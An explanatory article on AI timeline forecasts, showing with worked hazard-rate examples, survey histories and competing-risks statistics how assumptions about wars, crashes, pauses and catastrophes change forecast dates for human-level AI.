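# AI timeline forecasts and the assumption of no major disruption: how wars, crashes, pauses and catastrophes change the expected date of human-level AI

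## What a timeline forecast is and where disruption enters it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually at or near that of skilled humans. Forecasters include AI researchers answering surveys, users of prediction markets, "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong forecasting record) and small research groups that build quantitative models. Governments, companies and charities use these forecasts to judge how soon they need to prepare.

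Most of the work in a timeline forecast goes into estimating how fast AI systems are improving and how far they still have to go. But the arrival date also depends on events that have little to do with the technology. A war could cut off the supply of advanced chips, a financial crash could end the funding for them, and a government could order a halt. Some forecasters account for such events and others leave them out, often without saying so. As a result, two forecasters can agree on everything about AI and still publish dates that are years apart.

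### The milestones behind "human-level AI"

Human-level AI has no single agreed definition. Its commonest other name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe as "a family of related concepts". Five members of the family recur in current forecasts, listed here roughly from the narrowest to the widest:

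- Automated Coder: the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use this definition; all three belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
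- High-level machine intelligence: AI that matches or beats an ordinary worker in most occupations.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- Transformative AI: AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

A forecaster can expect an Automated Coder within two years and still think transformative AI is decades away.

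A forecast date also needs to refer to a specific stage of AI's development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it measurably affects the economy. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the lag for AI may be much shorter, but not necessarily zero. A recession that kept ordinary firms from adopting AI would push back the economist's date but might not change the researcher's. Most forecasting methods try to predict when the capability will first exist.

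### Medians, percentiles and hazard rates

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. Forecasters usually report its 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile, which are the dates by which they give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In April 2025 Lifland put the median at 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some year after 2050, so the interval extends four years before the median and more than twenty after it. Timeline forecasts nearly always have a longer tail on the late side, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but can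 arrive arbitrarily late.

Because the distribution has a long tail of later years, the single most likely year comes before the median. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their scenario of AI overtaking humans, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI.

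The other tool needed is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that something happens given that it has not happened yet. The simplest case is a hazard rate that never changes. Suppose human-level AI has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. The chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is then e^(−0.1*t*), so the chance that it has arrived is

P(arrival within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−0.1*t*).

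Setting this to one half gives a median of ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or 6.9 years. Setting *t* to 10 gives 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

| Years from now | Chance that AI has arrived |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 10% (10th percentile) |
| 5 | 39% |
| 6.9 | 50% (median) |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 23 | 90% (90th percentile) |

At a constant rate of 10% a year, the chance that AI arrives within ten years is 63% rather than 100%, because each year's 10% applies only to the futures in which AI has not yet arrived. (The formula applies the rate continuously. A single 10% chance each year would give 65%, a difference too small to matter here.) The average wait is ten years, three years longer than the median, because a few very long waits raise the average.

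With a constant hazard rate, if five years go by without human-level AI, the median is still 6.9 years away. In real forecasts, the hazard rate usually rises as AI systems approach the milestone. It should fall again if the milestone keeps failing to appear, since that is evidence that some obstacle is harder than it looked. The constant case is still a good baseline, because any change in its dates after adding a war or a crash comes only from that event.

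### What drives AI progress, and what a shock can hit

AI progress depends on compute, money, researchers and ideas. Compute is the amount of calculation developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and models have improved with it along fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Money buys the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity. The largest technology firms planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. Researchers supply the ideas for better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same compute.

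A disruption comes from outside the ordinary course of AI research and moves the arrival date by at least some stated amount, such as a year, so a slower supply of any of these inputs is not by itself a disruption. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and human research labour to slow in the ordinary course of things, and progress to slow as a result, before counting any help from AI itself. A good forecast of the technology already includes such slowdowns. It should also include the chance of a technical plateau, where existing methods stop yielding much. Tighter credit, public backlash and regulation do count as disruptions, and Sarma and colleagues think they are among the events that could bring on another "AI winter", a long spell of stagnation.

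Different shocks affect different inputs. A blockade of chip factories reduces compute directly, while a crash reduces funding first and compute later, when firms cancel orders. A pandemic affects people, and regulation can affect whichever input the law names. Ideas are the hardest to destroy because published algorithms survive a war or a crash, but developing new ideas still takes people and compute for experiments.

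In 2026 AI systems became a substantial part of the research workforce. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used these figures to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is less sure of the cause and argues that extra compute for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. On either account, a shock that deprived a laboratory of its chips would remove much of its recent speed, because AI systems doing research and the experiments themselves both run on chips.

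### Two forecasters and a war

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, make forecasts in January 2027 from the same data. Both think that, without disruption, human-level AI would arrive at a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. Ada publishes a median of 6.9 years, or late 2033.

Ben also follows international politics. He sees a 30% chance that a war is about to break out and stop all AI progress for five years, after which work would resume exactly where it left off. In the 70% of futures without war, his chances are the same as Ada's. In the other 30% every date on her curve moves five years later. After the first five years, his chance that AI has still not arrived is therefore

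0.7 × e^(−0.1*t*) + 0.3 × e^(−0.1(*t* − 5)),

and this falls to one half at 8.7 years. Ben publishes a median in September 2035, and his chance of AI within ten years is 56% where Ada's is 63%.

Ben is no more sceptical about AI than Ada is, though a reader who saw only their two dates would think so. If asked for his median supposing that no war comes, he would give Ada's answer. Ada may think a war just as likely as Ben does and have left it out because she wanted to describe the technology. She gives an undisrupted forecast, which is the arrival date supposing that no disruption happens. Ben gives an overall forecast, which is the date AI will actually arrive, taking into account every disruption and its probability (in his simple world, war is the only one). Averaging the two medians would produce a date that is neither kind of forecast.

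Lifland and Jurkovic published forecasts of both kinds in 2025. They charted their models' results on the assumption of no catastrophe, slowdown or break in supply, and also gave "all-things-considered" dates. The AI Futures Project explains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these are forecasts of what will happen in the world. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. The gap of two or three years doesn't measure the effect of disruption alone, because he was also correcting for other things the models left out.

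Ben's war is simpler than any real one because it starts at once or never, and it stops research completely. A real war would begin at an unknown date, quite possibly after human-level AI had arrived, which would be too late to delay it. The difference between an overall forecast and an undisrupted one therefore depends heavily on how far off human-level AI would be without disruption.

### How near the forecasts are in late 2026

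The nearest current forecasts put major milestones about a year away. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The largest single reason for this abrupt change was METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier in August. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, then gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

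Others who read the same evidence moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli's main objection is that METR measured only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields before it can outdo experts in them, and collecting that data could take a long time. This is a good objection to the forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but a much weaker one to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

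Expert panels forecast the most distant dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065; superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' dates leave out the 20% of futures in which the milestone does not come this century. Including those futures, and treating the panel's medians as one person's forecast, gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between those two years.

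Recent experience gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. The same panel forecast the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with 80% success. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. These were all short-range forecasts, and nobody has a track record on human-level AI itself. *Shrinking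 AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

The further away the forecast date, the more likely an outside shock is to happen first. If a great-power war has a hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance that it starts before the end of 2027 is about 2%, and a forecaster who expects human-level AI by then can leave it out with little effect on the forecast. The chance that it starts before the end of 2050 is about 38%, so a forecaster whose median is that date and who ignores war has left out a substantial risk.

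The same reasoning fails for disruptions that AI progress makes more likely. Lifland and colleagues follow their forecast for 2027 with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. Mowshowitz expects timelines to lengthen if laboratories or governments act on such calls. A 2% hazard rate based on quieter years would badly understate the chance of a pause if people grow more alarmed as human-level AI gets closer.

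## Finding what a published forecast assumes

A reader could tell Ada's forecast from Ben's only by learning what each had assumed about war. In a published forecast, that assumption can be hard to find. It may be in the preamble to a survey question, the caption under a chart or a list of model inputs, and people who quote the date often leave it out.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a conference when human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 35 people answered and that their median year for a 50% chance was 2050. The condition excluded only catastrophes that halt progress, so respondents could ignore a nuclear war that ended research, but they should still have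 counted a ten-year delay if they expected one from a depression or a government ban.

Müller and Bostrom used a wider condition in their own survey, in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and say when high-level machine intelligence would exist, defined as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited about 550 people, including participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 answered. Their median years were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

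Respondents could tick "never", and 16.5% did so for the 90% mark. Since the question excluded major disruption, these people presumably doubted the technology itself. The published medians leave out the "never" answers, so 2075 is probably too early as a summary of the whole group's views.

The research group AI Impacts kept the clause about disruption in its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, of whom 1,714 answered the question on high-level machine intelligence. This milestone has the same name as the one in the earlier survey but is much harder to reach, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

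| Survey | Milestone | Stated condition | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | No major negative disruption to science | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Same | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Same | 2060 |
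| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | None | 2116 |

The clause leaves open which events count as a major negative disruption. A world war that closed the universities clearly would count. A ban on training large AI models is less clear because it would leave most of science untouched, so one respondent might ignore the possibility while another added years for it. A collapse in AI investment is ambiguous in the same way.

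AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". In its questions about individual tasks, such as writing a hit song, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to, whether or not it would. Under that definition, the milestone would not be delayed if a laboratory held back from building a system it could build, but it would be delayed by a halt to the research needed to reach that point.

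Some older polls asked for the earliest date that machines could match human intelligence, which invites respondents to suppose that nothing goes wrong. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, for example, the organisers asked for "the earliest" that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never.

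None of these surveys included the same question with and without the clause, so its effect on the answers is unmeasured. The closest comparison is in the last row of the table. In 2023, a question with no clause about disruption was put to 774 respondents about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their even-chance date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible reason. They also point out that these respondents had first considered several specific occupations, and that some may have been thinking of physical work or actual adoption.

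A rough calculation suggests that the missing clause explains little of the gap. The answers about every task fit a constant hazard rate of 2.9% a year, which gives an 11% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For disruption alone to move the 50% date to 2116, respondents would also have had to expect a hazard rate of nearly 3% a year for an event that permanently ends AI progress. That means an even chance of such an event by 2047, which few people believe. The same rates would give full automation a 28% chance by 2037, but respondents gave it 10%.

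Still, a smaller effect of several years is quite possible, since other changes in wording made a large difference. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but within 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

The abstract by Grace and colleagues keeps the condition, introducing the 2047 date with "if science continues undisrupted". Others drop it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the survey's dates as 2047 or 2116 "depending on the definition", and then cites an aggregate of prediction markets that put AGI at 50% by 2030. The survey date supposes that nothing major goes wrong and the market date does not, so part of the difference between them could come from their conditions. (In this case the markets gave the earlier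 date despite having to count disruption, so the disagreement about the technology is larger than it looks.)

### The AI Futures Project's change of condition

Forecasts from models should be easier to check because their makers publish the inputs, but their assumptions can still be unclear. It took more than a year to settle what the AI Futures Project's dates assumed, even though the project publishes more detail than almost anyone.

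Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast assumes no large catastrophes such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the AI companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. They state these assumptions in the caption of their main chart, but their later description of one of the two models repeats only the first two. That model does include an ordinary slowdown, in which growth in compute halves from 2029 because investment cannot keep rising at the same pace.

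They then gave an "all-things-considered" forecast, which was to take in "geopolitics and macroeconomics" as well as the models. These are the median years for a superhuman coder:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks model | All things considered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Three professional forecasters | – | 2032 | 2033 |

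The dates in the last column are one to three years later than the models' dates. The forecast doesn't show how much of this gap was for wars and recessions, but later events suggest that the share was small, at least for Lifland. In May 2025 he corrected both models without changing the assumption about disruption, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030, almost as late as his April forecast. In December he wrote that he had gone later than his model because of "unknown unknowns", and he was glad that he had.

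By then the AI Futures Project had a new model, and Lifland adjusted its results in the same way. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened his range, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. His reasons, which he discussed at length, included recent benchmark trends, AI companies' revenue growth, his intuition and some private information, but not wars, crashes or regulation.

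In January 2026 the AI Futures Project described its "all things considered" dates as forecasts of what will happen in the world, but it withdrew that description in mid-2026. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns. In practice, the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. From then on, the group would forecast what happens "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

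Their stated reason was that such a forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. This is true for a government deciding whether to intervene, which needs to know how soon AI would arrive if it did nothing. It can't learn that from a forecast that already counts on intervention. Someone who has to plan for the actual date is worse off, because they must now estimate the chance and length of a slowdown themselves, but not by much, since the earlier forecasts contained no worked-out estimate of it.

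The change also affects how to read the group's other numbers. The AI Futures Project still uses the phrase "all things considered", but with a different meaning. In the mid-2026 update, for example, Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He did this to account for bottlenecks and errors that the model leaves out, but he still assumed that development goes at full speed. The same update charts changes in the group's AGI dates since 2021, and the dates on that chart are not all clearly based on the same assumption.

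The new wording also has gaps. The group's only example of what the wording excludes is government intervention. Read strictly, "as fast as is technically feasible" would also rule out a company's decision to use its chips to serve paying customers rather than for research. Yet it might not rule out a blockade that cut off the supply of chips, because AI could still progress as fast as was feasible with the chips that remained.

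### Forecasts with a partial condition or none

In other models the assumption is mostly in the inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of 2032 for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development, "at current rates" of growth in compute and algorithmic progress. The model takes as given that compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, then more slowly until 2058. The human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Growth in these inputs slows but never stops or reverses, so the model cannot produce a future in which a war destroys half the chip supply.

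The note predicts that any reasonable model will show superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". This states only part of what the forecast assumes, because a financial crash could also delay progress and is neither a technical wall nor a deliberate slowdown.

Forecasts that extend a trend line, the simplest method, usually come with no stated conditions. In an example from the AI Futures Project, leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and the total was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This assumes six more years of uninterrupted growth at the same rate. The group calls the method somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled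 off, but gives it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

A trend line includes the effects of any disruption in the years it is based on. The record of time horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic extended begins in 2019, so it covers the Covid-19 pandemic and the chip shortage that followed. If those events slowed AI, the slope already reflects it. Extending the line therefore allows for future shocks, but assumes they will be no worse than recent ones. That assumption becomes less safe the further the line is extended. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

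Questions on Metaculus, a website where users forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, are meant to produce overall forecasts. On a typical question, users predict when a described AI system will exist, and the question resolves when it does, regardless of any disruptions that delayed it. But users may not have thought about wars or crashes, and they have little to gain from predicting a catastrophe severe enough to close the website.

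The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median date of 2050, conditional on the milestone arriving this century. That condition excludes futures in which a war ends research for good, but not those in which a depression delays AI from 2040 to 2055. The median is therefore neither a forecast that assumes no disruption nor one that covers every future. Unlike forecasters who only extend a trend line, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned explicit probabilities to war, pandemic and depression in a 2023 paper on the chance of AGI by 2043.

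### Why forecasters leave disruption out

Few forecasters do this. One possible explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take because they picture the work going to plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. Their average prediction was 33.9 days, and their average estimate if everything went as badly as it possibly could was 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than the worst-case estimate, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

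Simply imagining trouble does not seem to fix this. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which some participants described a pessimistic scenario for a task before predicting when they would finish it. Doing so did not make their predictions later. If the same holds for AI, asking a forecaster to think about a war over Taiwan will do little unless the forecaster also estimates the war's probability and the delay it would cause.

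The planning fallacy may not hold for AI forecasts. Buehler and his co-authors found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, and most AI forecasters are predicting someone else's work. Many of them have also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The planning fallacy is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasts are too early overall. It is better evidence that people who forecast by imagining the steps to a goal tend to leave out interruptions.

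*AI 2027* was built in roughly this way. Its story is unusually smooth, with AI improving month by month until it surpasses humans and no war or financial crash interrupting it. Lifland explained how this can happen in episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include such an event. But the main story covers about 30 months, and the chance of at least one such event in that time is 1 − 0.97^30, or 60%, so the story as a whole can be unlikely even though each step is likely.

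Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to avoid this mistake but probably had not done enough. This was difficult because any particular shock would have been improbable, and including one would have given critics an easy target.

The company FutureSearch, whose forecasters supplied the 2033 median in the table above, argued in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) that the AI 2027 team had left out earlier government intervention "for the sake of the narrative", although it might turn out to be the most important consideration of all. The day before the scenario appeared, the United States had imposed large tariffs affecting foreign chip suppliers. In the scenario, the government does become heavily involved, but only once AI is already very capable, and in one of the two endings development slows for a few months. The AI 2027 team thought major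 intervention was unlikely before anyone had built an automated research engineer, so the disagreement is partly about facts. If AI takes longer than the scenario supposes, as FutureSearch expected, governments have more time to act first.

The team responds to complaints about the date by saying that 2027 was close to their most likely year and was never meant as a median for the whole group. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, his median had moved later, and shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. This is a fair answer about the date, because shocks and technical obstacles push the median later while barely moving the most likely year. It doesn't address the complaint about the story, because readers who take the scenario as a picture of the next few years will still expect too few interruptions.

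Confusing the two kinds of date can also make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. Someone who compares the "2027" in the title with a median the same people published later will conclude that they pushed their forecast back by years. In January 2026, after news reports about its new dates, the AI Futures Project published a correction showing that its medians had moved gradually.

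### Questions to put to a forecast

- What exactly is the milestone, and does it have to be feasible, built or in wide use?
- Is the date a most likely year or a median? Does it leave out people who answered "never", or futures beyond some cut-off?
- What condition did the forecaster state, word for word? Check the question wording, chart captions and appendices.
- Which shocks does that condition remove? Go through war, financial crash, regulation, voluntary slowdown and pandemic one at a time, because most wordings cover some of them and are unclear about the rest.
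- In a model, can compute, money or the number of researchers ever fall? If they only rise, the model contains no severe disruption, whatever the accompanying text calls the forecast.
- In a trend extrapolation, which shocks occurred during the years used to draw the line?
- If the forecaster adjusted the date for outside events, what probability and delay did they give each one? An adjustment with no breakdown may be mostly for errors in the model.
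- Has the condition changed since the forecaster's previous date?
- Would the forecaster give an earlier date if they knew for certain that no war, crash or halt was coming? If so, the forecast already counts some disruption. If not, either it leaves disruption out or the forecaster thinks it would make no difference, and it is worth asking which.

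## Choosing exactly what to condition on

If a survey asks when human-level AI will arrive "assuming no disruption", respondents can read the condition in three ways, each of which gives a different median. One respondent might imagine a world in which disruptions cannot happen and give the date for that world. Another might take the futures she expects, discard those in which a disruption comes before AI, and give the date for the rest. A third might take the phrase to mean only that nothing is going wrong at present, and so still count the wars and crashes he expects later.

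If a disruption can begin in any year, it matters whether a forecaster assumes it can't happen or discards the futures that contain it. Ben's forecast didn't show this part of the problem, because the war in it could only begin immediately or not at all.

### Three forecasts from the same beliefs

Suppose human-level AI has a hazard rate of 10% a year, as before, and disruption has a hazard rate of 3% a year. A disruption stops all progress for ten years, after which work resumes where it left off. Let *T* be the number of years until AI would arrive without disruption, and *X* the number of years until the first disruption. *T* and *X* are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

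The undisrupted forecast ignores *X* altogether:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−0.1*t*).

This is Ada's curve, with its median of 6.9 years.

The arrived-first forecast covers only the futures in which AI comes before any disruption:

P(*T* ≤ *t* | *T* < *X*) = 1 − e^(−0.13*t*).

The 0.13 is the sum of the two hazard rates, which is the rate at which either AI or a disruption arrives. When the first of them arrives, the odds are 10 to 3 that it is AI. Those odds are the same every year, so the wait has the same distribution whichever comes first. Its median is ln 2 ÷ 0.13, or 5.3 years.

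The overall forecast covers every future. AI arrives after *T* years if no disruption comes first, and after *T* + 10 years if one does. Within the first ten years, AI can therefore arrive only in futures where no disruption preceded it:

P(arrival within *t* years) = (10/13) × (1 − e^(−0.13*t*)), for *t* up to 10.

The factor 10/13 is the share of futures in which AI comes first. The formula reaches one half at 8.1 years. After year ten the delayed futures begin to contribute as well, which adds

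(1 − e^(−0.1(*t* − 10))) − (10/13) × (1 − e^(−0.13(*t* − 10))).

This is the chance that AI would have arrived by year *t* − 10 but a disruption came first. It assumes that no second disruption follows, which affects only the last two figures in the right-hand column below.

| | Undisrupted | Arrived-first | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 6.9 years | 5.3 years | 8.1 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 63% | 73% | 56% |
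| Chance within 20 years | 86% | 93% | 78% |
| 90th percentile | 23 years | 18 years | 29 years |

The arrived-first median is earlier than the undisrupted one, even though neither counts any delay, because slow futures leave more time for a disruption. If AI would take two years, it has a 94% chance of arriving before any disruption. That chance falls to 55% if it would take twenty years and 30% if it would take forty. Discarding the disrupted futures therefore removes a larger share of the slow futures than of the fast ones.

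The effect grows as the risk of disruption rises. If the hazard rate of disruption were 10% instead of 3%, the arrived-first median would fall to 3.5 years, while the overall median would be more than ten years. Someone who mistook arrived-first dates for forecasts of how fast the technology will develop would conclude that a higher risk of war speeds up AI.

This bias comes from conditioning on no disruption *before AI arrives*. Conditioning on no disruption for a fixed period, such as the next twenty years, doesn't have the same effect, because the remaining futures include slow ones as well as fast ones. If disruption and AI are independent, the chance of AI within ten years is still 63%, the same as in the undisrupted forecast.

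### Competing risks

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, where one event can prevent another from happening or being seen. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces the subject to 1760, when the mathematician Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from the risk of dying of anything else.

A medical example shows how much the choice of forecast can matter. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026), in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, followed 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein, and counted how many had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death within ten years. During that time 48% of the patients died of something else. If the calculation treats those patients as if they had merely left the study, the ten-year risk comes out at 30.7%. If it counts their deaths, the risk is 23.5%. The higher figure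 corresponds to an undisrupted forecast and the lower one to what actually happens to patients. (The parallel with AI is not exact, because a war would usually delay AI whereas death is final.)

The higher figure depends on the assumption that the patients who died of something else would otherwise have had the same risk as those who lived. No amount of data of this kind can show whether that is true, as Tsiatis (1975) proved for any number of causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. The paper gives each cause a "potential survival time", the age at which an animal would die if that were the only cause. An experimenter can observe only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. Whatever the pattern of deaths, some set of independent survival times would produce exactly the same pattern. A model that assumes independence will therefore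 fit the data perfectly even if the causes are strongly related, so a good fit is no evidence that they are independent.

Tsiatis illustrated this with two causes of death that he deliberately made dependent. The first had a hazard rate of 0.1 when acting alone, the same as Ada's figure. By his formulas, that cause alone would kill 63% of animals by age ten (in arbitrary units). A researcher who wrongly assumed independence would calculate 86% under the weaker of the two dependences Tsiatis tried, and nearly 100% under the stronger.

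Even if a perfect prediction market gave the correct chances, for every future year, that AI had arrived first and that a disruption had come first, many undisrupted forecasts would fit those prices, though only within a limited range. Lindqvist gives bounds that hold however AI's arrival and disruptions are related. The undisrupted chance is at least the chance that AI has arrived before any disruption, and at most the chance that either has happened. In the example, those are 56% and 73% within ten years. The true figure would be 73% if disruptions during the decade struck only in cases where AI was about to arrive, and 56% if they struck only in cases where AI was still more than ten years away. If AI's arrival and disruptions were independent, it would be 63%.

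If the undisrupted hazard rate is also constant, as in Ada's forecast, it must be at least 10% and less than 13%, which narrows the range for the median to between 5.3 and 6.9 years. Independence gives the latest date in this range, so a forecaster who wrongly assumed independence when working back from the market's prices would get an undisrupted date that was too late.

The ways around Tsiatis's result help less with AI than with patients. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which extra explanatory variables make it possible to recover the separate distributions. A medical researcher can compare thousands of patients who differ in age and treatment, but human-level AI will arrive only once. Another way is to assume a particular form and strength of dependence, which gives a single answer. Most AI forecasters start from the technology and add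 disruption afterwards, so they don't need to recover the undisrupted forecast. But they still have to assume something about dependence to produce an overall forecast, and they should state that assumption and try more than one.

### Five options from clinical trials

In drug trials, patients often stop taking the drug, switch to another or die before the trial ends. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that drug regulators share. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) calls these "intercurrent events" and gives five strategies for dealing with them. Each strategy has a rough counterpart in timeline forecasting. The last column uses the example with hazard rates of 10% and 3%.

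| ICH strategy | In a trial | In a timeline forecast | Chance within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result whether or not the event happened | Overall forecast | 78% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the event had not happened | Undisrupted forecast | 86% |
| Composite | Count the event as an outcome in itself | Date of AI or a disruption, whichever comes first | 93% |
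| While on treatment | Use results only up to the event | Chance that AI arrives before any disruption | 71% |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event | Futures with no disruption for the whole 20 years | 86% |

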